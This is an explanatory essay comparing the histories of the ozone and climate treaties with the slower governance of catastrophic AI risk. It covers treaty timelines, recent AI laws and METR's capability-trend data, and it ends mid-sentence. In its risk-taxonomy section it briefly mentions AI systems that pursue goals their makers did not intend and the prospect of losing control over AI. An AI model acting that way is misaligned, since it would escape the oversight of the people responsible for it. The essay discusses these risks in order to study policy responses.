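# Climate change as a precedent for delayed action on AI risk

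## The ozone and climate precedents, and why AI is compared with them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes civilization-scale harm through loss of control, misuse or loss of human power. People who write about this risk often compare it with ozone depletion and climate change, two dangers that industry created in the atmosphere. Thirteen years after the first scientific warning about ozone, governments agreed to phase down the chemicals that destroy it. Greenhouse gas emissions, however, kept rising for decades after scientists first warned about climate change. Both cases are histories of mobilization, the steps by which a society moves from a first expert warning to binding limits that reduce the danger. If the response to AI follows the ozone precedent, limits may be in place before the most dangerous systems exist, but they probably won't be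 if it follows the climate precedent.

### How the two kinds of pollution do their damage

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, some 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs the part of sunlight that damages DNA. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and their selling point was that they hardly react with anything. That stability turned out to be the trouble. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where harsh ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. The chlorine then goes through a cycle of two reactions:

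- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (a chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule)
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂ (a stray oxygen atom takes that oxygen away, which frees the chlorine)

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the idea in 1974. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground and, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), probably causes more skin cancer worldwide.

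The atmosphere lets most sunlight through to the ground, which warms and emits infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide and methane absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. With more of these gases in the air, the planet takes in more energy than it loses, and it warms until the two balance again. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so part of the warming comes decades after the emissions.

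Scientists were long uncertain about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which it narrowed to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021. The older range left plenty of room for argument because it covered outcomes from a nuisance to a disaster.

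The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that CFCs and carbon dioxide both last for decades or longer, so they pile up and every year of delay makes both problems worse. Both also mix through the whole atmosphere, so the damage doesn't depend on which country emitted them.

### What the treaties require

The ozone treaties began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to cooperate but required no cuts. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries extra time. Amendments then required a full phase-out and added more chemicals. A standing panel of engineers and economists advises the parties on substitutes.

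Climate diplomacy copied the first half of this design. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set the goal of stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, again without binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, intended as the counterpart to the Montreal Protocol, bound industrial countries to bring emissions on average 5% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Negotiators failed to agree on a successor in Copenhagen in 2009. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead set a shared limit of well below 2 °C of warming, preferably 1.5 °C, and lets each country write its own target and report on it. Governments must submit a pledge but have no legal duty to meet it.

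The Montreal Protocol limits a list of products, while the Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal and leaves the limits to the parties. Grundmann describes this difference with two terms from planning theory. Ozone was a "tame" problem because everyone could recognize the solution, which was to stop making certain chemicals so that atmospheric chlorine would return to its natural level. With a "wicked" problem like climate, the parties dispute even the measure of success. He observes that nobody in the debate proposes returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million.

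No treaty like those on ozone or climate change covers catastrophic AI risk. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not specifically address the possibility of human extinction.

### What the AI danger consists of

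Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause. Misuse covers people who deliberately do harm with AI, for instance by designing a pathogen. Misalignment covers systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Systemic risk arises as AI spreads through the economy and government until very few people hold power, or until most people can no longer run their own affairs, even if no one misuses AI and no system malfunctions. They also separate catastrophes, which hit something like a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential catastrophes, which allow none. The term "catastrophic AI risk" covers both. The distinction still matters for the comparison with climate, because governments can tighten a weak climate treaty after a bad decade, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct a weak policy.

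Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they add that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Their argument rests on the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone prevention where harm may be irreversible. They conclude that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI.

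Perhaps they do, but the 1992 climate convention contains the same principle in almost the same words, and emissions kept rising under it. So far, a legal duty to take precautions has had little effect without limits attached.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. In early May he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, also reported that Hinton found AI harder because the remedy for climate change is obvious, since people can just stop burning carbon, while it is not at all clear what to do about AI.

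The contrast is weaker than it looks, because AI has an equally blunt remedy in stopping work on more capable systems. Hinton had discussed a six-month pause that same week and called it "utterly unrealistic", because China would carry on if the United States stopped. People have made the same political objection to cutting carbon for thirty years. Hinton does have a point about the technology, though. Engineers know how to build a power station that emits no carbon, but he did not think anyone knew how to build a highly capable AI system that is sure to stay under control.

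Demis Hassabis uses the comparison to argue for acting quickly on AI. He runs Google DeepMind, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), so he is asking for rules that would bind his own firm. In October 2023 he said that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate, was living with the consequences, and must not allow the same delay with AI. He wanted to begin with a scientific body like the IPCC, IBTimes UK reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. By February 2025 he was more pessimistic. "Just look at climate," he told Axios (2025) at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain had declined to sign the closing statement on AI. He took the weak cooperation on climate as a bad sign for AI.

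The ozone history gives some reason to doubt that an IPCC for AI would speed up action. Grundmann disputes the popular account in which scientists agreed and governments then acted. The report he considers perhaps the most important on long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol, and even that report reflected agreement on the decline but not on its causes. The IPCC has put climate change on the agenda and kept it there for decades, but it has not brought emissions down.

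Other writers want to use the Montreal Protocol as the model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international body that would halt unchecked development of advanced AI, and cites the CFC phase-out as proof that the world can agree to such measures. The proposal describes a smooth move from CFCs to safer substitutes called HFCs, though HFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the Protocol in 2016 to cut those too. The substitutes mattered a great deal because they let people keep their refrigerators. For AI, the nearest substitute would be weaker systems that do most of the same jobs, and the proposal says that most current AI development could continue. It is unclear whether customers and armies would accept weaker systems.

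In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) distinguishes a "small" world, in which people can calculate risks, from a "large" one, in which they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. He places both climate and AI partly in the large world and asks scholars to be modest about prediction. His account of climate suggests that experts can get a hearing before they settle their differences. Drawing on the work of Bentley Allan, he holds that scientists got climate onto the agenda by presenting it as a security problem with uncertain and possibly catastrophic consequences, without first turning the uncertainty into calculable risks.

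By autumn 2026 the comparison had reached the general press. In *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen*, a commentary on a Swiss news site, Toggweiler (2026) wrote that researchers had warned about the climate for 75 years and that people must not make the same mistake with AI. Some people who work on climate dislike this development. After floods in Nepal, Prideaux (2026) wrote in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* that an imagined AI apocalypse was drawing attention away from a disaster already under way. Her complaint could be entirely right even if AI is also dangerous.

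### Four lessons from other global risks

The most systematic comparison, *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022), covers biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Biotechnology has precedents for debating risky research, such as the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The first nuclear weapons programmes are an example of a technology race. The asteroid case shows that officials can come to take a risk seriously even if people laugh at it at first. The fossil fuel industry played down the danger of global warming, and AI companies could do the same with the risks of AI.

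From these cases they draw four general lessons, which GCRI lists in its summary of the chapter (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works):

1. The extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to motivate action against it.
2. People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings shape how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain.
3. Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed or fail depending on whether the people who stand to lose from them give their support.
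4. Wider social and political conditions shape both the risks and the responses.

The lesson about severity should worry people who campaign on AI, because much of the public case for acting on AI consists of saying how bad things could get. If severity were enough, governments would have acted on climate change long ago. The ozone case, which is not among the four, supports the same lesson, since governments acted sooner on ozone loss even though it threatened less than the worst climate outcomes do. The lesson about losers looks the most useful in practice, because campaigners can use it to decide whom to talk to. The lesson about social and political conditions is so general that it is hard to dispute or to use.

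In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Wiener and Rowell (2025) look only to climate policy for lessons about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

### Testing the resemblance

Those who liken AI to climate usually have four features in mind.

The harm spreads over so many people, and arrives so long after the act that causes it, that few have a strong reason to organize against it. *What AI governance can learn from climate* adds that feedback on a decision comes only after the damage has begun. The established companies that earn money from the activity are rich and have reason to resist limits. Experts disagree in public, or seem to, and decades pass without adequate action.

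The last feature, decades of inaction, differs from the others because it is the result that needs explaining, so it cannot also be one of the causes. With AI, those decades have not happened yet. "Inaction" is also too strong a word for the climate response. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, Second Thoughts credits slow, stubborn climate work with making solar power cheaper than coal. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, calls the climate response inadequate but still enormous compared with what exists for loss of control over AI.

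The other three are candidate causes of delay, and so are conflict between states, conflict within them, and division between political parties. Three questions sort the candidates:

- What did the feature do in the climate case?
- Did the ozone case have it too?
- Does AI have it?

If a feature slowed climate policy, was weak or absent in the ozone case, and is strong for AI, it is a reason to expect a similar delay on AI. If AI lacks that feature, the prospects look better. A feature that was just as strong in the ozone case as in the climate case cannot by itself explain why climate policy moved more slowly.

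Comparing only two cases gives limited evidence about why the response to ozone depletion was faster. The standard method of finding a cause by comparison, which John Stuart Mill set out in 1843, requires two cases that differ in only one respect. Grundmann, who thinks the similarities between ozone and climate are superficial, gives at least six differences: CFCs came from a handful of producers, made up a small part of the economy, had cheap substitutes, and involved few countries; the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole came as a shock; and the goal was clear. Any of these six, alone or in combination, could account for the faster response, which makes 63 possible explanations. Evidence from inside each case about who blocked what and why can rule some of these out, so the test begins with what a feature did rather than whether it was present.

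Two cases are also too few to estimate how often the world responds quickly to a global danger. They show that both quick and slow responses are possible, but not that half of all such dangers get a quick response or that AI has an even chance of one. They can still support a modest claim, such as the lesson that a grave danger does not always bring adequate action, because one example is enough to establish it.

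Industry resisted controls in both cases, but the opponents of climate action had far more allies, with far more to lose. Chemical companies fought CFC controls from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. American producers began to change their position in 1986, while European producers kept citing scientific uncertainty. Five companies in four countries dominated world production of CFCs, whereas energy, transport, housing and farming all emit greenhouse gases in every country.

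## How long each response took

Whether a response counts as quick or slow depends on which events mark its start and end. The same five steps apply to all three cases: a first credible warning, an official assessment, a first major binding rule, a first binding international limit, and a measured fall in the dangerous activity, which is the only step that makes anyone safer.

| Step | Ozone | Climate | AI |
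|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1974 | 1965 | 1965 or 2014, depending on what counts |
| Official assessment | 1976 | 1979 | 2025 |
| First major binding rule | 1978 | 1990 | 2024 |
| First binding international limit | 1987 | 1997 | None |
| Measured fall in the activity | From about 1989 | None that has lasted | None |

### Ozone: thirteen years to a limit

Two years after Molina and Rowland published their theory, the US National Academy of Sciences backed its main findings. In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. World output fell for a few years, but growing use in refrigerators, foams and solvents brought it back to roughly its 1974 level by the time of the Montreal Protocol.

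Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol thirty months later, in September 1987. The Antarctic ozone hole was discovered between the two. The 1987 terms would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. Governments tightened them in 1990 and again in 1992, when industrial countries agreed to stop making CFCs by 1996. World consumption of CFCs dropped from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001. Countries have now phased out over 99% of the controlled substances, according to the environmental magazine The Earth & I.

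Countries are still adding to the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled substances. A 2016 amendment on HFCs required rich countries to begin cuts by 2019 but gave a few of the hottest countries until 2032, according to The Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*.

The atmosphere responds much more slowly than the factories did. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2025 hole was one of the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) put the missing ozone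 at 36.7 million tons on the worst day, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. Weather changes the hole from year to year, so one mild season is weak evidence, but it fits the trend. Full recovery is expected 92 years after the first warning, even though ozone is the model case of a quick response.

### Climate: limits without a fall

In November 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers sent him a report on pollution with an appendix on carbon dioxide. They warned that the gas might change the climate measurably, perhaps markedly, by 2000. The remedy they discussed was to make the Earth reflect more sunlight, for instance by scattering bright particles over the oceans, and they did not propose burning less fuel.

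In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that range in 2013. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the warming had begun, and governments set up the IPCC that year. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. Governments signed the UN framework convention on climate change at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

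The Kyoto Protocol came 32 years after the 1965 report, while the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first ozone warning. This comparison makes the ozone response look better than it should, because Molina and Rowland named the chemicals responsible, while Johnson's advisers did not call for any cuts. Kyoto took 18 years if we count from the Charney report and nine if we count from 1988. By the 1988 count, the world agreed to limit greenhouse gases faster than it agreed to limit CFCs.

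The choice of starting date doesn't change the result. CFC consumption fell by nine tenths within 14 years of the Montreal Protocol. The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets as a group, with much help from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, but emissions elsewhere grew by far more than theirs fell. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity will emit more CO2 in 2026 than any year before* that annual carbon dioxide emissions are heading for a record high, 29 years after Kyoto.

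Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that fossil fuels and cement will release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. UNEP also counts methane and the other greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts that total at 58.4 billion tonnes for 2025, about the same as in 2024.

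### Was the climate response "inaction"?

Climate policies have reduced emissions, UNEP argues in the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), although people who cite climate as a warning often talk as if nothing had happened. UNEP adds that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected. The Global Carbon Project calculates that total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Second Thoughts notes that a solar panel in 1975 cost about 400 times what it did in 2023, so most of today's remedies were not on sale when the first warnings came.

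Projections of warming have come down too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected 3 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Its latest projections are 2.8 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

The same numbers also support the opposing case, because carbon dioxide accumulates even when emissions grow more slowly. Humanity can emit another 150 billion tonnes before it uses up the budget for 1.5 °C, which would take less than four years at the current rate. Carbon Brief reports that returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, whereas present pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. This year's small drop in fossil emissions was also partly a side effect of the conflict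 in Iran, which raised oil prices, and oil emissions fell by 1.9%.

The United States has meanwhile reversed several of its climate commitments and policies. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect a year later. Congress cut short the tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars in July 2025. In January 2026 the administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, and in February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on them. By contrast, every state is a party to the Montreal Protocol.

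The limited progress on climate has come mostly from cheap technology and national policy. Binding international limits, which are what people usually have in mind when they ask for an AI treaty, contributed little.

### AI: many rules, no limit

The first AI warning dates from 1965, the same year as the report to Johnson. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was speculating about a machine that nobody knew how to build. He had nothing like the measurements of rising carbon dioxide that Johnson's advisers had, so it would be unfair to say that governments have delayed acting on AI risk for 61 years.

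A better starting point is 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in the press about AI. In an open letter of January 2015, AI researchers asked for more work on making AI safe and beneficial, but not for limits on AI.

Politicians began to pay attention in 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. They also commissioned an official assessment, the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025.

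A response on the ozone schedule would produce a binding international limit in 2027 if counted from 2014, or in 2036 if counted from 2023. Diplomats have not been moving in that direction. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that by 2025 the Bletchley summit series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and that many people at that year's summit thought it was more like a trade show. He also cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven states had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives and about a hundred had joined none.

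Lawmakers have been busier at home. The main measures differ in whether they bind and in what they ask for:

| Measure | Status | Main demands on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the largest models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
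| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

There are already enough of these laws that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a guide to them for laboratory staff. None of the three state laws limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. A developer can keep developing models if it publishes its framework, follows it and reports its accidents. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical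 harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later.

The EU comes closest to a limit. Under its AI Act, developers must reduce the risks they find, and since August 2026 the European Commission can fine them or require them to withdraw a model. The effect of these powers depends on whether the Commission uses them. In November 2025 it had already proposed postponing other parts of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months.

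Congress has imposed no rules on AI, and Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 14 September 2026, as several heads of AI companies were asking for more oversight, Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to its first deadline, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

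By the standards of the ozone history, nearly all of this belongs with Vienna, and nothing yet corresponds to Montreal.

In the Ethics Centre essay *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) argues that the world takes climate change far more seriously than AI. For climate change, he lists the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, and rules that force listed Australian companies to disclose their climate risks. For loss of control over AI, he lists a handful of underfunded institutes, some voluntary commitments, and a research community that would fit into one conference hall. He also says that nobody requires safety testing before release, but this overlooks the EU's testing duty.

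He is right about the size of the gap, but he compares four decades of work on climate with about three years of serious attention to AI. In 1991, three years after Hansen's testimony, the climate response consisted of one IPCC report and a few carbon taxes in northern Europe. After about as long, the response to AI includes an international assessment and several binding laws, so it is not obviously behind. However, there may not be four decades in which to address the risks of AI.

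### How much AI changes during a negotiation

Delaying climate action adds warming at a fairly steady rate. Every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to UNEP figures in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. At that rate, a two-year delay for talks adds about 0.04 °C. Nobody can make a similar estimate for delay on AI, but METR tracks how quickly AI systems gain ability.

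Its measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. This length is the time a person needs, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks around that length, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on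 the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, horizons would double about 6.7 times during a two-year negotiation, growing by a factor of about 100. If AI could manage a task that takes a person 27 hours when the talks began, it could manage one that takes more than a year of full-time work when they ended. Over the thirty months between Vienna and Montreal, the factor would be more than 300.

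The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 197 days for those released since 2019. Over two years, those doubling times give growth by factors of 48 and 13. Even the lower factor would turn 27 hours into about two months of full-time work.

The trend holds up well within METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had given a similar margin in March, when its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

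Increasing task length by the same multiple also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because current models are far beyond 30-minute tasks.

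A more damaging objection is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while most jobs do not. METR itself found that models do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. An extrapolation of the trend to 1 September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller, and it was growing more slowly. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different capability index, not from METR's direct tests, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion alone, and it suggests that a hundredfold gain on METR's tasks would be a much smaller gain in office work.

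The trend could also steepen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because AI does part of the research.

Short-range forecasts have had a mixed record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and she judged her guess much too low. November's figure of 27 hours, though measured on different tasks, is close to her original guess. If the trend continued for thirteen years, the time from Molina and Rowland to Montreal, the horizon would double 43 times and exceed the age of the universe. The trend will stop or lose its meaning long before then, but nobody knows when.

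Longer horizons mean that rules written for one generation of systems will apply to another, though they don't necessarily mean more danger. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement in 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028. At November's rate, horizons will grow roughly thirtyfold between the governor's signature and the first audit.

In 2023, Second Thoughts advised people worried about AI to prepare for a long effort, as climate campaigners had, and to spend the early years building organizations and trust. It also conceded that AI would probably move faster than climate change, and that governments would have to slow AI down if safety work could not keep up. Three years later, that concession looks more important than the advice. There is a case for waiting. Chesterman recalls a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology: early on, a technology is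 easy to control but its harms are uncertain, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive. That shift took decades with climate change, but with AI it could happen within one round of talks.

The Montreal Protocol addresses this problem by letting its parties vote to tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, without a new round of ratification. They have done so several times. An AI treaty with a similar clause could start weak and catch up later. But the Montreal parties meet once a year, and at November's rate AI time horizons would grow tenfold between meetings.

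## Harm that arrives late and is spread over many people

Explanations of slow climate policy usually begin with who gains and who suffers. People who burn coal get electricity at once, while the damage comes later, much of it in other countries. Hardly any of the victims can trace a flood or a failed harvest to a particular power station, so politicians hear little from them.

Harm spread thinly over many people gives each of them little reason to oppose it. Suppose a rule would cost one company $100 million and save 100 million people $2 each. The gains are twice the costs, but the company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend it. If the harm is also delayed, many of the people who would gain from the rule do not exist yet. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, points out in the Australian Treasury's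 *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages.

Living voters do not make up for the absence of future voters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

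### How late the harm from carbon dioxide is

The warming from a single release of carbon dioxide is estimated to peak about a decade later, which suggests that the delay before climate harm is less physical than people often assume. Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, said that the damage done today would not be visible for at least 50 years. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, combined 15 models of how carbon dioxide leaves the air, 20 estimates of climate sensitivity and 20 models of how slowly the oceans warm, for a total of 6,000 combinations. The median time to peak warming was 10.1 years, and 90% of the results lay between 6.6 and 30.7 years.

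The peak comes this early because two slow processes offset each other. The oceans warm slowly, but in the meantime oceans and plants remove some of the gas from the air, and after about a decade the two effects balance. Warming from very large releases takes longer to peak, though most of it also comes early. Most of the warming then persists. In the median case, 82% of the maximum remained after a century, and the atmospheric scientist Pieter Tans told Climate Central (2014) that the curve was "more like a step" than a peak.

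Climate harm arrives late mostly because it accumulates, and much less because each emission takes long to act. Ricke and Caldeira's median estimate was 0.0022 °C of warming for each billion tonnes of carbon. The world now emits about 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year (not counting the oxygen in carbon dioxide), so a year of global emissions adds about 0.026 °C, which nobody can notice against ordinary weather. The damage grows because each year's warming adds to that of earlier years, and because ice sheets and sea level keep responding for centuries.

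In *CO2 warming effects felt just a decade after being emitted* (2014), Ricke said the mistake about timing had played a key part in the failure to agree on policy. But her study did not model politics, and the corrected figure has been available for twelve years without bringing agreement. People who cut emissions get some benefit within their own lifetimes, but each person's share is too small to notice.

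### Skin cancer was late too

The harm from ozone loss was also late and scattered, yet the response to it was not slow, so those two features alone can't explain slow climate policy. *A One Health Perspective on Cancer* identifies cumulative ultraviolet exposure as the main driver of skin cancer. Someone whose exposure rose in childhood might fall ill fifty years later.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has modelled the cancers that the Montreal Protocol will prevent among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* gives the totals as 432 million keratinocyte cancers (the common kinds, which seldom kill), 11 million melanomas and 2.3 million deaths. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* reports from the same model that only people born in 2040 or later will escape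 all the extra cancer from ozone loss. Some people born in the 2030s will live past 2100, so CFCs from twentieth-century spray cans could still be causing cancers more than a century after their release. The totals are rough because the model assumes that habits in the sun, screening and the mix of skin types stay the same.

The victims could not have identified the cause either. In *The relationship between skin cancers, solar radiation and ozone depletion*, Moan and Dahlback (1992) reported that Norway's melanoma rate rose by 350% among men and 440% among women between 1957 and 1984. Measured ozone levels implied no increase in harmful sunlight over those years, so ozone loss did not cause the rise. They estimated that losing a tenth of the ozone would raise melanoma by 19% among men and 32% among women. An increase of that size would have been very hard to detect in a country where the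 rate had already more than quadrupled for other reasons.

In both cases the harm was late, scattered and hard to trace, so those features cannot by themselves explain why climate policy moved more slowly than ozone policy. The two dangers differed in where the victims lived. In 2020 doctors diagnosed about 30 melanomas per 100,000 people in Oceania, against 0.9 in Africa and 0.4 in Asia. The people most at risk from ozone loss were pale-skinned, and many lived in the rich countries that made and used most of the CFCs. Climate change does much of its damage in poor countries that emitted little. Voters in rich countries therefore had a reason to support controls on CFCs, even if the harm to them was decades away, and it helped that they already feared cancer.

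### What a distant loss is worth today

A government that knew exactly what damage to expect would still have to decide how much a loss in a hundred years should count now. Economists usually answer with the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future dollar loses value in today's decisions. Pure time preference, δ, is the part of r that comes from caring less about something merely because it happens later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures aversion to inequality, or how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone who is richer. The product η × g accounts for the fact that an extra dollar will do our descendants less good if they are richer than we are.

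Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a time preference of 0.1%, an inequality aversion of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. Nordhaus himself put the gap between their recommendations down to the discount rate and not to the science, the Cato Institute notes. (His later models use somewhat lower rates.) A loss L that arrives in t years is worth L / (1 + r)^t today, so a loss of $1 trillion comes out as follows:

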